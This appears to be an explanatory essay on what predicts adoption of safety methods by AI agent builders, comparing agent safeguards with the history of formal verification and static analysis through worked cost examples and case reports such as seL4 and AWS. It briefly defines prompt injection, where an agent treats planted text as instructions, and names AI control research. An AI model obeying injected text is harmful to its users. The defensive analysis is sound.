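# What predicts whether AI agent builders adopt safety research methods

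## Formal verification, static analysis and agent safety techniques

Programmers look for errors mostly by testing, which means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Two other families of methods are meant to catch errors that tests miss. Static analysis automatically inspects code, without running it, to find likely errors. Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive checking to show that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. Researchers have worked on such proofs since at least the 1960s, according to *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman et al., 2024).

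Industry has adopted static analysis much more widely than formal verification. Some large firms run a static analyser on every code change. Google uses Clang Tidy heavily in code review, according to *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (Horváth, Kovács and colleagues, 2024), and Facebook runs Infer on mobile apps with over a billion users. Formal verification has succeeded in aircraft software, metro lines and cloud services, but mostly in a few critical components. In *Formal Methods*, Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) reviewed a long list of these successes and concluded that they had not brought formal methods into daily software development.

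AI agent builders now have their own safety techniques to choose from, but the agent ecosystem generally lacks standardised safety practices, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The earlier adoption of formal verification and static analysis offers a way to guess which agent safety techniques will be widely adopted.

### A worked example: division by zero

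The fragment below adapts an example from Horváth and colleagues. It shares out a shop's orders among the staff on duty.

```
divide(x, y):
    return x / y

if closed:  staff = 0
else:       staff = 4

if not closed:
    print divide(120, staff)    # call A
print divide(60, staff)         # call B
```

A tester who runs this for an open day sees 30 and 15, both correct. On a closed day, call B divides by zero and the program crashes, but the tester finds this only if somebody thought to test a closed day. Random testing is unlikely to find it, because a tool that fed `divide` random pairs of 32-bit integers would draw a zero divisor about once in 4.3 billion tries. Testing can show that an error exists but, as ter Beek and colleagues stress, can never show that a program has none. It does require little from the engineer, who supplies only an input and the right answer.

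A static analyser tracks what it can about each variable. `staff` is 0 on one branch and 4 on the other, and a simple analyser keeps a single summary where the branches rejoin. If it records "may be zero" whenever any branch sets a zero, it warns about both calls. The warning about call A is a false positive, since call A runs only on open days. If it records a zero only when all branches agree, it prints no warning and misses the crash at call B. An analyser that follows every path separately gets both calls right, but each independent branch can double the number of paths, so twenty can produce about a million.

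Makers of static analysis tools have to choose between missing some bugs and raising false alarms. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) describes a sound analysis as one that covers every possible execution to prove that errors are absent, but produces false positives as a result. According to *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013), most commercial bug finders give up soundness because false alarms irritate customers. Engineers don't have to write a specification to use static analysis, because errors such as dividing by zero are mistakes in any program, but they do have to read the warnings and decide which ones matter.

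Deductive verification is the kind of formal verification that proves program code meets its specification. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* explains that GNATprove, a prover for the Ada-based language SPARK, turns each operation that could fail at run time into a logical formula. For a function `divide` that divides by y, the formula is y ≠ 0, and nothing inside the function guarantees it. In a University of Edinburgh course handout, GNATprove warns that the divisor in a similar function might be zero and gives a second, less obvious warning about overflow.

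To deal with the possible zero, the engineer adds a contract requiring callers to pass a non-zero y. GNATprove generally does not look across function boundaries, according to AdaCore's *GNATprove by Example*, so it relies on contracts for information about other functions. It assumes y ≠ 0 when checking `divide` and must prove that y ≠ 0 at each call. The proof succeeds for Call A, because there are four staff on an open day, but fails for Call B, which shows the engineer where the crash is without running the program.

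The remaining problem is overflow. In *SPARK*, a thread on an Ada programming forum, Sobczak (2013) concentrated on ruling out a zero divisor, but the proof still failed. Another user explained that dividing the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, by −1 gives a number one larger than the maximum, 2,147,483,647. Random testing would hit that pair about once in 18 billion billion tries.

Formal verification takes work, even for obvious facts. Programmers using the verifier in Kansas State University's *Integer Division and Modulo* must prove that a divisor is not zero even when it is a nonzero constant. On real projects, Huisman and colleagues cite an estimate that formalising requirements may take about 30% of the total time before coding begins, although later phases then get shorter. A proof also covers only what the specification states. If a shop's program should divide orders by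 the number of vans but divides by some other nonzero number, the proof that the divisor is not zero still succeeds.

Model checking replaces the written proof with a search. The engineer supplies a model of the system and a property, and the tool checks the property in every state the model can reach. Here it would find that `closed = true` leads to `staff = 0` and then to the failing call, and print that path as a counterexample. The search is automatic, but the states can be too many to fit in the computer's memory, so someone has to simplify the model first. Type systems are a light form of verification that most programmers already use. A compiler that rejects any program that adds a number to a truth value guarantees that no run of an accepted program will do so. A language with a type for non-zero integers could guarantee y ≠ 0 in the same way.

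Formal verification and static analysis overlap. Ter Beek and colleagues classify static analysis as a lightweight formal method, and Huisman and colleagues list the static analyser Infer among the successes of formal methods. Some analysers aim at proof. The one in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* takes the conditions it tries to prove directly from the source code, so engineers don't have to write a costly specification. But *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found only 19 papers that backed their analysis with formal proofs.

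### AI agents and their builders

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or an API (an interface to another program). It works in a loop. The model receives a task and replies with an action, such as a command to delete a file. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffolding, executes the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counted a product as an agent only if it could pursue a broad goal, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things in its environment and handle loosely worded instructions. An agent's wrong command may run before anyone reads it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when somebody acts on it.

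An agent builder is anyone who makes an agent that others use. Model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models and sell agents built on them. Product companies pay to use another company's model and write the scaffolding around it. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In-house teams build agents for their colleagues, often on a vendor's platform. Open-source projects publish code that anyone can install and configure on their own machine.

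Control can split further within a single product. On HubSpot's Breeze platform, HubSpot runs the orchestration while business customers configure what their own agents do. Staufer and colleagues point out that the platform provider cannot foresee every use and its customers cannot inspect the model.

### Safeguards and who can apply them

A safeguard is any mechanism that limits, checks or records what an agent does.

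| Safeguard | How it works | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Feedback during training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and resist attacks | The model developer; others only by fine-tuning an open-weight model or buying a vendor's fine-tuning service |
| Input and output filters | A classifier or rule screens what enters and leaves the model | The model developer or any other builder |
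| Approval controls | An action waits until a person or a policy authorises it | Any builder; often the user gives the answer |
| Sandboxing | Actions run in an isolated environment, so that errors cannot spread | Any builder, or a user with the skill to set it up |
| Permission policies | Rules list the files, commands, tools and sites that the agent may use | Any builder, or the customer's administrators |
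| Adversarial testing | Testers attack the agent and record what gets through | Anyone with access, though repairs fall to whoever controls the faulty part |
| Monitoring | People or software watch actions and logs for signs of trouble | Whoever runs the agent or hosts the model |
| Formally checked rules | A checker compares an action or plan with a rule in logic | Any builder able to write the specification |

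Whether builders adopt a safety method depends largely on who owns the model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) separates methods that developers apply in training from those applied when a model becomes part of a product. A company that rents its model cannot retrain it to resist prompt injection (text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction), but it can add protections around the model. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) recommends external guardrails as backstops for this reason. Telling the model to be careful is a weaker measure, because a long conversation can push safety instructions out of the limited text that the model holds at once.

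A symbolic guardrail enforces an explicit rule in ordinary code or logic, without relying on a model's judgement. Most permission policies are symbolic guardrails, and so is CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), an agent using CaMeL cannot perform an action with side effects until a deterministic program issues a temporary pass.

Formally checked rules apply the method from the division example to agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) represents a plan as a sequence of actions π = (a₁, …, aₙ) and a safety property as φ, for instance that authentication must precede any access to data. The checker determines whether π satisfies φ before, during or after the run. Writing the specification is again the hard part. On one benchmark in the review, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from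 plain language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning.

Safeguards that are easier to implement also have drawbacks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a sandbox blocks some of the work users want done, and that human overseers tend to defer to the machine and are limited in how fast they can make decisions. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), approval gates add expense and make the agent less responsive.

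### Adoption as a ladder

Adoption means regular use of a method in real work. A method can fall short of this at several stages. It may be available to builders but not installed in their code or product. It may be installed but not on by default, so it runs only if someone turns it on. When it does run, people may ignore its output. They may also act on the output for a while, then drop the method because of deadlines or staff changes.

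Staufer and colleagues found that several platforms for building agents offer guardrails as optional modules, so the number of platforms with such modules does not show how many agents run them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) inspected 157 open-source agent projects and recorded only that a mechanism was present, which does not establish that it works. A project may document a safeguard but never test it, or check a risky action in interactive mode but allow it unchecked in automatic mode.

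Defaults also complicate the count, because new users get a safeguard without choosing it. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs tasks in a sandbox by default, and Anthropic's Claude Code starts in read-only mode and needs the user's authorisation to write. HubSpot's platform requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can operate without it.

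The useful measure for static analysis is the fix rate, the share of a tool's warnings that developers act on. If an analyser runs on every change and prints 1,000 warnings, of which engineers fix 20, coverage is complete but the fix rate is only 2%. Similarly, approval prompts can appear every time without providing a real check if a user clicks yes to all of them. Counts can also understate adoption. A few specialists may verify one component that millions of people then rely on, which would barely affect a count of engineers who write proofs.

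### Candidate predictors and kinds of evidence

Four factors might explain how far up the ladder a method gets. The first is the money, computing time and delay it adds, which a break-even model compares with the losses the method prevents. The second is the training engineers need to use the method and interpret its results. The third is the benefit it adds to the methods a team already uses, so a powerful prover is worth little where ordinary tests would have caught the same errors. The fourth is visible failures, which may prompt builders or regulators to take up a method they had passed over.

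The evidence on these techniques varies in kind and strength. Theory predicts whether a feature should encourage or discourage adoption, but not by how much. Company case reports show that a method can work somewhere, but they over-represent enthusiasts. Huisman and colleagues admit that many of the success stories in formal methods depended on an individual researcher championing the method. Hard figures on benefits are even scarcer. Ter Beek and colleagues knew of only one analysis of formal methods that covered both financial and economic costs and benefits, and it concerned railways.

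Field records, such as logs of warnings and fixes, show what engineers did at the firms that publish them. To learn why, researchers have to use surveys and interviews, which capture only the reasons people remember and are willing to give. Audits of shipped agents can cover many builders at once, but only what is visible from outside. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and received substantive comments from the developers of only 4 of the 30 agents in their index, so a blank entry may mean that a safeguard doesn't exist or that it isn't publicly documented.

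Experiments are better at isolating a cause, but they usually use artificial tasks. Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the nine main claims in their review the lowest grade of certainty because each rested on one or two studies in narrow domains. Before-and-after accounts of accidents and new rules are closer to real decisions, but models, prices and competitors may also have changed in the same months.

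## Theories of why engineers take up a safety method

### The break-even account

Mike Dodds spent years on sales calls for Galois, which carries out formal methods projects for clients, and most of those calls ended without a project. He explains why in *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*. In his model, every project has costs and benefits, and every client has a break-even line below which a project isn't worth doing. Costs include money, time, staff and anything else the project demands of the organisation. Benefits include security, reliability, sales and peace of mind. Dodds admits that the model is very inaccurate, but he thinks it explains why formal methods are rare, since many potential projects fall below the line.

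Famous successes do little to change a company's decision about whether to verify its software. The operating system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert show that useful industrial software can come with a proof, but both were built with research funding. An ordinary company has to value the proof more than anything else it could buy with the same money.

Dodds found that many developers put the value of having fewer bugs and security flaws at roughly zero. They have "priced in" these problems. They expect a certain number and have learned to live with them, so a new tool that costs anything is too expensive. He met this attitude even among companies whose products fly or drive. Some had designed their systems to keep working when a part failed. One maker of high-assurance systems believed that its product was already more reliable than its competitors' and that reliability didn't affect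 its sales, though it did care about the compliance tests it had to pass before it could sell the product.

Of two methods with the same total cost and benefit, engineers should prefer the one that delivers its benefits gradually. In a typical proof project, the engineers write definitions, prove some intermediate results and finally prove the main theorem, and the client gets little benefit until that last step. A client with a modest budget might get only the definitions. When Dodds proposed four times as much time and eight times as much money, most clients never called back. Testing is much easier to sell because a few tests find a few bugs, and a few more tests will probably find a few more.

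The client also has to recognise the benefit. A theorem can run to a thousand lines of formal language, and a client who cannot read it may think it rules out every bug. When a bug turns up that the theorem did not cover, the client feels cheated.

Proof also competes with cheaper methods. Dodds roughly ranks methods by cost, with code review, documentation and testing at the cheap end, fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs) in the middle, and proof at the expensive end. Many teams have barely started on the cheaper methods, and Dodds finds it hard to tell a client with no test suite that a proof is the best use of its money. If engineers turn to proof only after exhausting everything cheaper, as happened with the cryptography library AWS LibCrypto, the market for proof shrinks to a few critical components at very cautious and wealthy organisations.

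### A worked example with two safeguards

The figures in this example are invented. A company runs an agent that edits code and manages servers, and expects its mistakes to cost $200,000 a year. A sandbox would cost $20,000 a year and remove 70% of that loss. A formal policy layer, which checks each action against rules written in logic, would cost $100,000 a year, mostly to pay the specialist who writes the rules. It would remove 80% of the loss that would occur without it.

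The yearly net gain from adding a safeguard is

net gain = b × L × (1 − r) × e − c

where L is the expected loss, b is the share of it that the company bears, r is the share that existing safeguards already remove, e is the share of the remainder that the new safeguard removes, and c is its cost. To begin with, the company bears the whole loss, so b = 1.

The sandbox removes $140,000 of loss and costs $20,000, a net gain of $120,000. The policy layer on its own removes $160,000 and costs $100,000, a net gain of $60,000. But once the sandbox is running, only $60,000 of loss is left. The layer removes 80% of that, or $48,000, and still costs $100,000, so adding it loses the company $52,000 a year, even though it removes a larger percentage of loss than the sandbox does.

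The table changes one thing at a time for a layer added after the sandbox.

| Change | Company's loss that the layer removes | Cost of the layer | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $48,000 | $100,000 | −$52,000 |
| Half of the loss falls on users | $24,000 | $100,000 | −$76,000 |
| An incident raises the estimated loss fivefold | $240,000 | $100,000 | +$140,000 |
| The layer's cost falls to $30,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 | +$18,000 |

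An incident can change the company's decision without changing the real risk, because the company acts on its estimate of that risk. The layer breaks even once the estimated loss reaches about $417,000, a little more than double the original figure. Required expertise has no separate row because it is included in the cost. An easier rule language would lower that cost by letting an ordinary engineer do the specialist's work.

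These sums all assume that the two methods work independently, so the layer stops the same share of the loss that gets past the sandbox as it would of the whole loss. Real safeguards may overlap more or less than that. If the layer mostly stops errors that the sandbox also stops, such as deleted files, it could remove as little as $20,000 of the remaining $60,000. If it catches everything the sandbox misses, it removes the full $60,000. At a cost of $100,000 the layer loses money either way, but at $30,000 the result ranges from a $10,000 loss to a $30,000 gain. A builder choosing a cheap second safeguard therefore needs to know which errors it catches, which an overall success rate doesn't show.

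### Who pays for the errors

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) suggests in *Prediction* that formal verification is rare partly because bugs are in part an externality, meaning that some of the harm falls on users rather than on the developers who make the decisions. He argues that even if developers bore all the harm themselves, proof would be too hard and expensive for most systems, though he expects AI to change that. The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, or about half a person-day per line.

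The invented example partly supports his view. Once the company has the sandbox, adding the layer would leave it $52,000 worse off even if it bore the entire loss itself, so the externality only makes a bad purchase worse. But for a company with no sandbox, moving half the loss onto users turns the layer's net gain of $60,000 into a net loss of $20,000, even though the company and its users together would still be $60,000 better off with it. The sandbox would still earn the company $50,000 after the same shift. Externalities should therefore most discourage companies from buying expensive safeguards that are only just worth having.

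Incentives should also affect some agent builders more than others. An in-house team whose agent wipes the company's files has hurt its own employer, while the volunteers behind an open-source agent may lose nothing when it wipes a stranger's files. If incentives drive adoption, the in-house team should be more willing to pay for safeguards, unless lawsuits, lost customers or regulation make other builders bear the losses their agents cause.

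In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies' published research. They sorted 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 into research areas, then asked whether each area would improve a company's reputation, help it meet regulation or make its products more useful. The table gives five of their eleven areas.

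| Research area | Papers | Incentives for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback in training | 31 | Makes models much more helpful and less likely to offend users |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) | 19 | Attracts technical staff and may help with rules on explainability; gains in usefulness are indirect |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Support a company's safety claims, and regulators increasingly ask for them |
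| Safety by design, including formal proofs | 2 | Attracts little public attention, is hard to mandate and adds little to current products |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Has little publicity value and no regulation behind it, but could allow wider deployment |

The top and bottom of the table fit the incentive account well. Human feedback began as a safety technique but also produced a better product, and it accounts for 39% of the papers. Formal proof had no such side benefit, and Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting safety by design. They expected work on control to grow somewhat if outside researchers showed it was promising.

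Interpretability fits less well, because it ranks second by number of papers despite weak commercial incentives. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, so Delaney and colleagues allow that the number may reflect one company's values and history. The incentive ratings are also their own judgements, and companies may keep some safety research private for commercial or security reasons. Publishing a paper doesn't mean that a company uses its method in a product. The mapping is best read as a record of where three companies' public research effort went before mid-2024.

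### Diffusion of innovations

Costs and benefits don't easily explain why the British Navy took so long to adopt citrus against scurvy. In 1601 Captain James Lancaster gave the sailors on one of his four ships three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day, and they stayed healthy. On the other three ships, 110 of 278 sailors had died of scurvy by halfway through the voyage. The navy physician James Lind got similarly clear results from oranges and lemons in 1747, but the navy didn't adopt citrus until 1795. It readily accepted new ships and guns during this time, so it wasn't opposed to new things in general. *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 2003) attributes the delay to rival remedies that had their own champions and to Lind's lack of standing in naval medicine.

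Rogers, a sociologist, argued that five attributes of an innovation largely determine how fast it spreads. Relative advantage is how much better people think the innovation is than what it replaces. Compatibility is how well it fits their values, past experience and needs. Complexity is how hard they find it to understand and use. Trialability is how far they can experiment with it on a small scale, and observability is how easily others can see its results. Complexity slows adoption, and the other four speed it up. Relative advantage and compatibility matter most.

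All five are matters of perception, which is the main way they differ from an outside expert's break-even calculation. A method with a large real advantage will spread slowly if engineers don't believe in it. Trialability resembles Dodds's point about early value. All the Iowa farmers in a classic study tried hybrid seed corn on part of their land before planting it everywhere, and the typical farmer took years to switch completely. An agent builder can try a sandbox on one task in an afternoon, but a formal policy layer is harder to try because it does nothing until someone has written at least one rule precisely enough for a machine to check.

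Safety methods have a further handicap because their purpose is to prevent harm. In an earlier edition of the book, Rogers's chapter *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption* (1983) defines a preventive innovation as one that a person adopts to avoid a possible unwanted event in the future. Seat belts, insurance and vaccination are examples. Preventive innovations spread slowly because their reward is delayed, uncertain and hard to see. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) describes the result of successful prevention as a "non-event". A builder whose agent had no accidents this year can't easily tell whether the sandbox prevented any.

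Private health care providers in the Republic of Srpska, part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, reacted to new safety and quality standards much as Rogers would expect. According to *Introduction of safety and quality standards for private health care providers*, those who did not adopt the standards saw no advantage in complying, and providers of every type found the standards complex and poorly suited to their needs. Few people could tell which providers were certified, which seems to have kept colleagues from discussing the subject.

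Preventive innovations tend to spread slowly, but there are exceptions. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen surveyed 284 people in Finland about renting a solar panel or buying a solar electricity contract. Solar power's preventive benefit, helping to limit climate change, made people more willing to sign up, contrary to the researchers' prediction. It contributed more to respondents' intentions than any other factor in the model. The respondents were volunteers on an electricity company's website who reported intentions rather than purchases, and they had heard about the threat of climate change for years. Still, the result suggests that prevention can be a selling point when people already take the danger seriously. For agents, a log of blocked attacks might help by showing engineers some of the incidents that were prevented.

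*Exploring Perceptions of Colorectal Cancer and Fecal Immunochemical Testing Among African Americans* repeats a figure that the five attributes explain 49% to 87% of the variation in adoption rates. Rogers warned in his 1983 chapter that most of the research was "postdiction". Researchers usually asked people about an innovation after it had spread, when adopters had every reason to call it advantageous. The attributes can also change as an innovation spreads. A pocket calculator, for example, cost about $250 in 1972 and about $10 a few years later. Rogers suggested three ways to predict adoption in advance, including extrapolating from earlier innovations, and rated them as better than nothing. A forecast for agent safeguards based on the history of formal verification is an extrapolation of this kind.

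### Developer acceptance

In a company, managers often choose the methods that engineers have to work with. Cynthia Riemenschneider, Bill Hardgrave and Fred Davis studied the engineers' side in 2002 in the University of Arkansas paper *RESISTANCE IS FUTILE*. They followed 128 developers at a Fortune 1000 company that had no prescribed process and was introducing a single methodology for the whole organisation. The developers saw a presentation, trained for six weeks and then received written instructions to start using the methodology. Six weeks later, they filled in a questionnaire about whether they intended to use it.

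The researchers compared five psychological models of why people accept a technology or change their behaviour. The best known, the Technology Acceptance Model, relies on how useful and easy to use people think a technology is. Each model included some of the factors that mattered, but none included them all. Usefulness was the key factor in the developers' intentions, but compatibility with existing practice, social pressure and an organisational mandate also counted. The university's summary adds complexity, whereas a related paper by Hardgrave, Davis and Riemenschneider, *Investigating Determinants of Software Developers' Intentions to Follow Methodologies*, lists only the first four as direct influences. All the developers had received the same written instructions, so the mandate factor presumably reflects how binding each developer thought they were.

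This account predicts that engineers can resist a safeguard even when it is worthwhile for their company, which a company-level break-even model would miss. Hardgrave pointed out that a methodology may raise a firm's productivity in the long run while slowing each developer down in the short run. If the firm pays people for individual output, a sensible developer will resist the methodology. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on shipping an agent by Friday may quietly switch off an approval control that saves the company money.

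The study is limited as evidence about safety because it covers one company and a general development methodology, and it measured intentions after only six weeks of official use. *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?*, a review of 79 studies, found that people's intentions to use a technology were likely to correlate with their actual use, but that their ratings of its usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. Engineers' survey ratings of a safeguard as useful are therefore weaker evidence of adoption than their stated plans to use it, and much weaker than records of use.

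### Ignorance, habit and poor tools

Many advocates of formal methods think adoption is slow because engineers haven't heard of the methods, are set in their ways, or are put off by bad interfaces and documentation. Dodds at Galois rejects this and says that engineers are "mostly rational" about costs and benefits within their own systems. His sales calls can't settle the question, because clients who call a formal methods company have already heard of formal methods and are at least curious about them. The calls therefore leave out the engineers the other explanation describes.

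Researchers had a similar argument over hybrid corn. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches attributed about 30% of the variation in its adoption rate to profitability, and he believed that social factors would cancel out in the long run. Rogers thought it ridiculous to treat economic factors as the only predictors, and complained that Griliches had used district and state totals without interviewing any farmers. A study of hybrid sorghum in Kansas found that compatibility mattered more than profit. The dispute died down after another economist reanalysed Griliches's data in 1980 and concluded that profitability and compatibility were complements. Engineers may well be similar, with profit and habit each explaining part of what they do.

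The two explanations are hard to separate because Dodds counts the time it takes to learn a tool as a cost. If engineers reject a tool with a clumsy interface, that supports both explanations. Defenders of the break-even account can also explain any refusal afterwards by pointing to a hidden cost. To test the account, a researcher would have to estimate the costs and benefits before the engineers decide.

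A researcher could test the break-even account against ignorance as an explanation by studying teams for whom a policy layer would be worth adopting, given the safeguards they already have and the hours they would spend learning to use it. If the break-even account is right, most of those teams should already be using the layer. If ignorance is the obstacle, few will be, and a short demonstration to a random half of them should produce a jump in lasting use, even though the price, the tool and the expected loss would not have changed.

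Habit and poor tools need slightly different tests. To test habit, the researcher could switch the layer on by default for some of the teams and let them switch it off with one click. If they keep it while otherwise identical teams never turn it on, inertia explains much of the difference, provided that the researcher has accounted for the effort of setting it up. For poor tools, the invented company with a sandbox allows a sharper test, because it would lose $52,000 a year by using the layer. A better interface that saved $10,000 of engineers' time would still leave a loss of $42,000, so a company that followed the break-even account would still refuse. If many companies in that position adopted the improved layer and kept using it, the old interface must have deterred them more than the lost time alone would explain.

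## Company case reports on formal verification

Much of the evidence on why organisations adopt formal verification comes from their own accounts. These are useful for learning what a project cost and how it started. They are much less useful for judging how often such projects fail, because engineers tend to write up the ones that worked, and many of the writers build or sell the tools they describe. Companies that reject formal verification rarely publish their reasons. The evidence on them comes mostly from Galois's sales calls and from the trading firm Jane Street, which explained its refusal only after reversing it.

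### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Its developers proved that the C code behaves as an abstract specification requires. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the design and coding of the kernel at 2.2 person-years and the proof at about 20. Of those 20, about 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof runs to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. A figure of 25 person-years also circulates. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, uses it for the whole project, including design and documentation, and points out that the proof leaves out the assembly code and 1,200 lines of C that start the system up.

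Klein and colleagues calculated a total cost of $362 per line, or about $3.1 million for the kernel and its proof. They expected a similar project to take 8 person-years the second time, at $127 per line, which is still twice what a standard cost model predicts for a kernel with no proof. But they also cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a security certification that demands less than their proof provides. The project therefore looks cheap to buyers of certified high-security software and very expensive to almost everyone else.

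Later changes also cost money, because small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. The team left some speed-ups out of the verified kernel. Passing a message took 227 processor cycles in the verified version and 188 in the fastest unverified one. Even the people who built the proof tools didn't think every proof was worth the effort.

Testing and early use found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then found another 144. These numbers don't show how many of the 144 a serious test campaign would have caught, because the early use consisted of some student projects and a port to another type of processor.

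CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. AbsInt, which sells the compiler, says the proof took six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. The engine maker MTU replaced an older compiler with CompCert for the control system of diesel engines in nuclear power plants. A report on that project, *CompCert*, describes how the switch earned credit towards certification under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear software.

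MTU's engineers needed a compiler anyway, and they used one that its developers had already formally verified. A company can adopt formal verification this way with almost no expertise of its own, as long as many other customers need the same product.

### TLA+ at Amazon Web Services

Most companies can't buy verified versions of their own designs from a supplier, so someone inside has to learn formal verification. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, began learning it in 2011. They used a model checker and TLA+, a language for describing a system's design in basic set theory and logic. Some of those engineers, Newcombe and colleagues, reported on the work in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015).

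AWS already used design reviews, code reviews, static analysis, stress tests and fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause failures. Newcombe was unhappy that bugs persisted anyway. He didn't consider formal methods at first because he shared the common view that they suited only tiny problems. He changed his mind after a researcher used them to find serious bugs in Chord, an award-winning protocol from MIT. He tried Alloy, the language used in that work, but it couldn't express the data structures AWS needed. He came across TLA+ in the appendix of a paper on another algorithm. His colleagues had almost no spare time to try it.

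DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012, gave the company's engineers a reason to use formal verification. The engineer who created its replication system had tested it at length on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He had also written informal proofs, which caught several bugs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. Running on a cluster of ten machines, the model checker found a bug that could lose customers' data. The shortest sequence of events that triggered it had 35 steps, and he was convinced that more reviewing and testing would not have found it. This is much better evidence than the seL4 bug count that formal verification adds value beyond other methods, because the team had already made a serious effort with less demanding ones.

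Newcombe also had to persuade colleagues to use TLA+. He called his presentation "Debugging Designs" and described TLA+ as exhaustively testable pseudo-code, avoiding the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". Right after the presentation, a team working on the storage service S3 asked for help. The team had been considering writing a Java program to try every possible execution of a new algorithm, and TLA+ made that unnecessary. By 2015 seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it in annual plans. Engineers at every level had learned it in two to three weeks, some of them on evenings and weekends.

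Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reported that as the method spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn TLA+ or to get much done with it. Brooker was also in the 2015 account, as an engineer who had taught himself the language and blogged about it. The two reports are consistent if the early users were unusually keen, and anyone who read only the first would have underestimated how much expertise matters.

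AWS responded by changing the specification language. Since 2019 it has developed P, in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages, much like the services they already build. Teams behind S3, DynamoDB and other major products have used it. In 2023 AWS added a tool that compares the logs of a running system with its P specification. In 2015, AWS engineers had written that they could check a design but had no way of knowing whether the code followed it. Comparing logs helps them check this for the runs it covers, and gives AWS a second use for each specification.

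For most other code, AWS relies on lighter techniques, such as fuzzing and simulations that control the order of events. Even these are new to many experienced engineers who join the company. Brooker and Desai say proof is worth the investment for critical security boundaries. Their examples are Cedar, a language for access permissions, and Firecracker, which isolates customers' virtual machines from the computers they run on.

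Formal methods also improved performance at AWS. A formal model helped engineers cut a database's commit protocol from two network round trips to one and a half. In another project, engineers sped up RSA encryption on an Amazon processor by up to 94% and proved that the faster code was still correct. Managers can see gains like these more easily than a prevented outage, which may be part of why AWS kept paying for formal methods. However, both accounts come from people who worked on the projects and had every reason to report good returns.

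### The LibCrypto proofs

AWS also paid for proofs about finished code. Most of the code in LibCrypto, its encryption library, descends from OpenSSL, which engineers have tested and audited for many years. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (Boston, Breese and colleagues, 2021) proves that two of the library's algorithms, AES-256-GCM and SHA-384, match their specifications at certain fixed input sizes. Six of the seven authors worked at Galois and one at AWS.

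The proofs took about nine person-months, including some work on the tools. Four engineers formed the core of a team that had worked together on verification projects for four years. Encryption code is also unusually well suited to proof because it is short, has few dependencies and implements a clear specification.

AWS could have replaced the old code with EverCrypt, a library whose developers wrote the code and the proof together, but the team ruled that out to keep the trust the existing code had built up. Switching would also have brought new risks and meant earning the old code's certifications again. So Boston and colleagues had to verify the existing source code without modifying it, and the proofs had to run in about an hour whenever the code changed.

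The price of a proof is also hard to quote in advance, because a small change in wording can add a lot of work that few clients would expect. According to Mike Dodds of Galois, one of the paper's authors, the team first proved the main theorems for fixed key sizes and then for any size. The two versions look almost the same, but for technical reasons the second took nearly as much work as the first.

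Dodds remembers a page of 30 or 40 caveats on what the proofs mean. A 2024 version of AWS's public list defines 25 caveats, though it covers more algorithms than the 2021 paper. The proofs assume that basic functions for managing memory work correctly. For AES-GCM, they cover encryption only when the data's length is a multiple of 16 bytes. Some neighbouring pieces of code were verified with different tools, so engineers have to assume that the code means the same thing in each tool.

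Dodds found that such caveats tend to disappear inside the client's organisation. The engineers simplify them, the chief technology officer hears only the results, and the publicity team announces that there are no bugs.

### Railways

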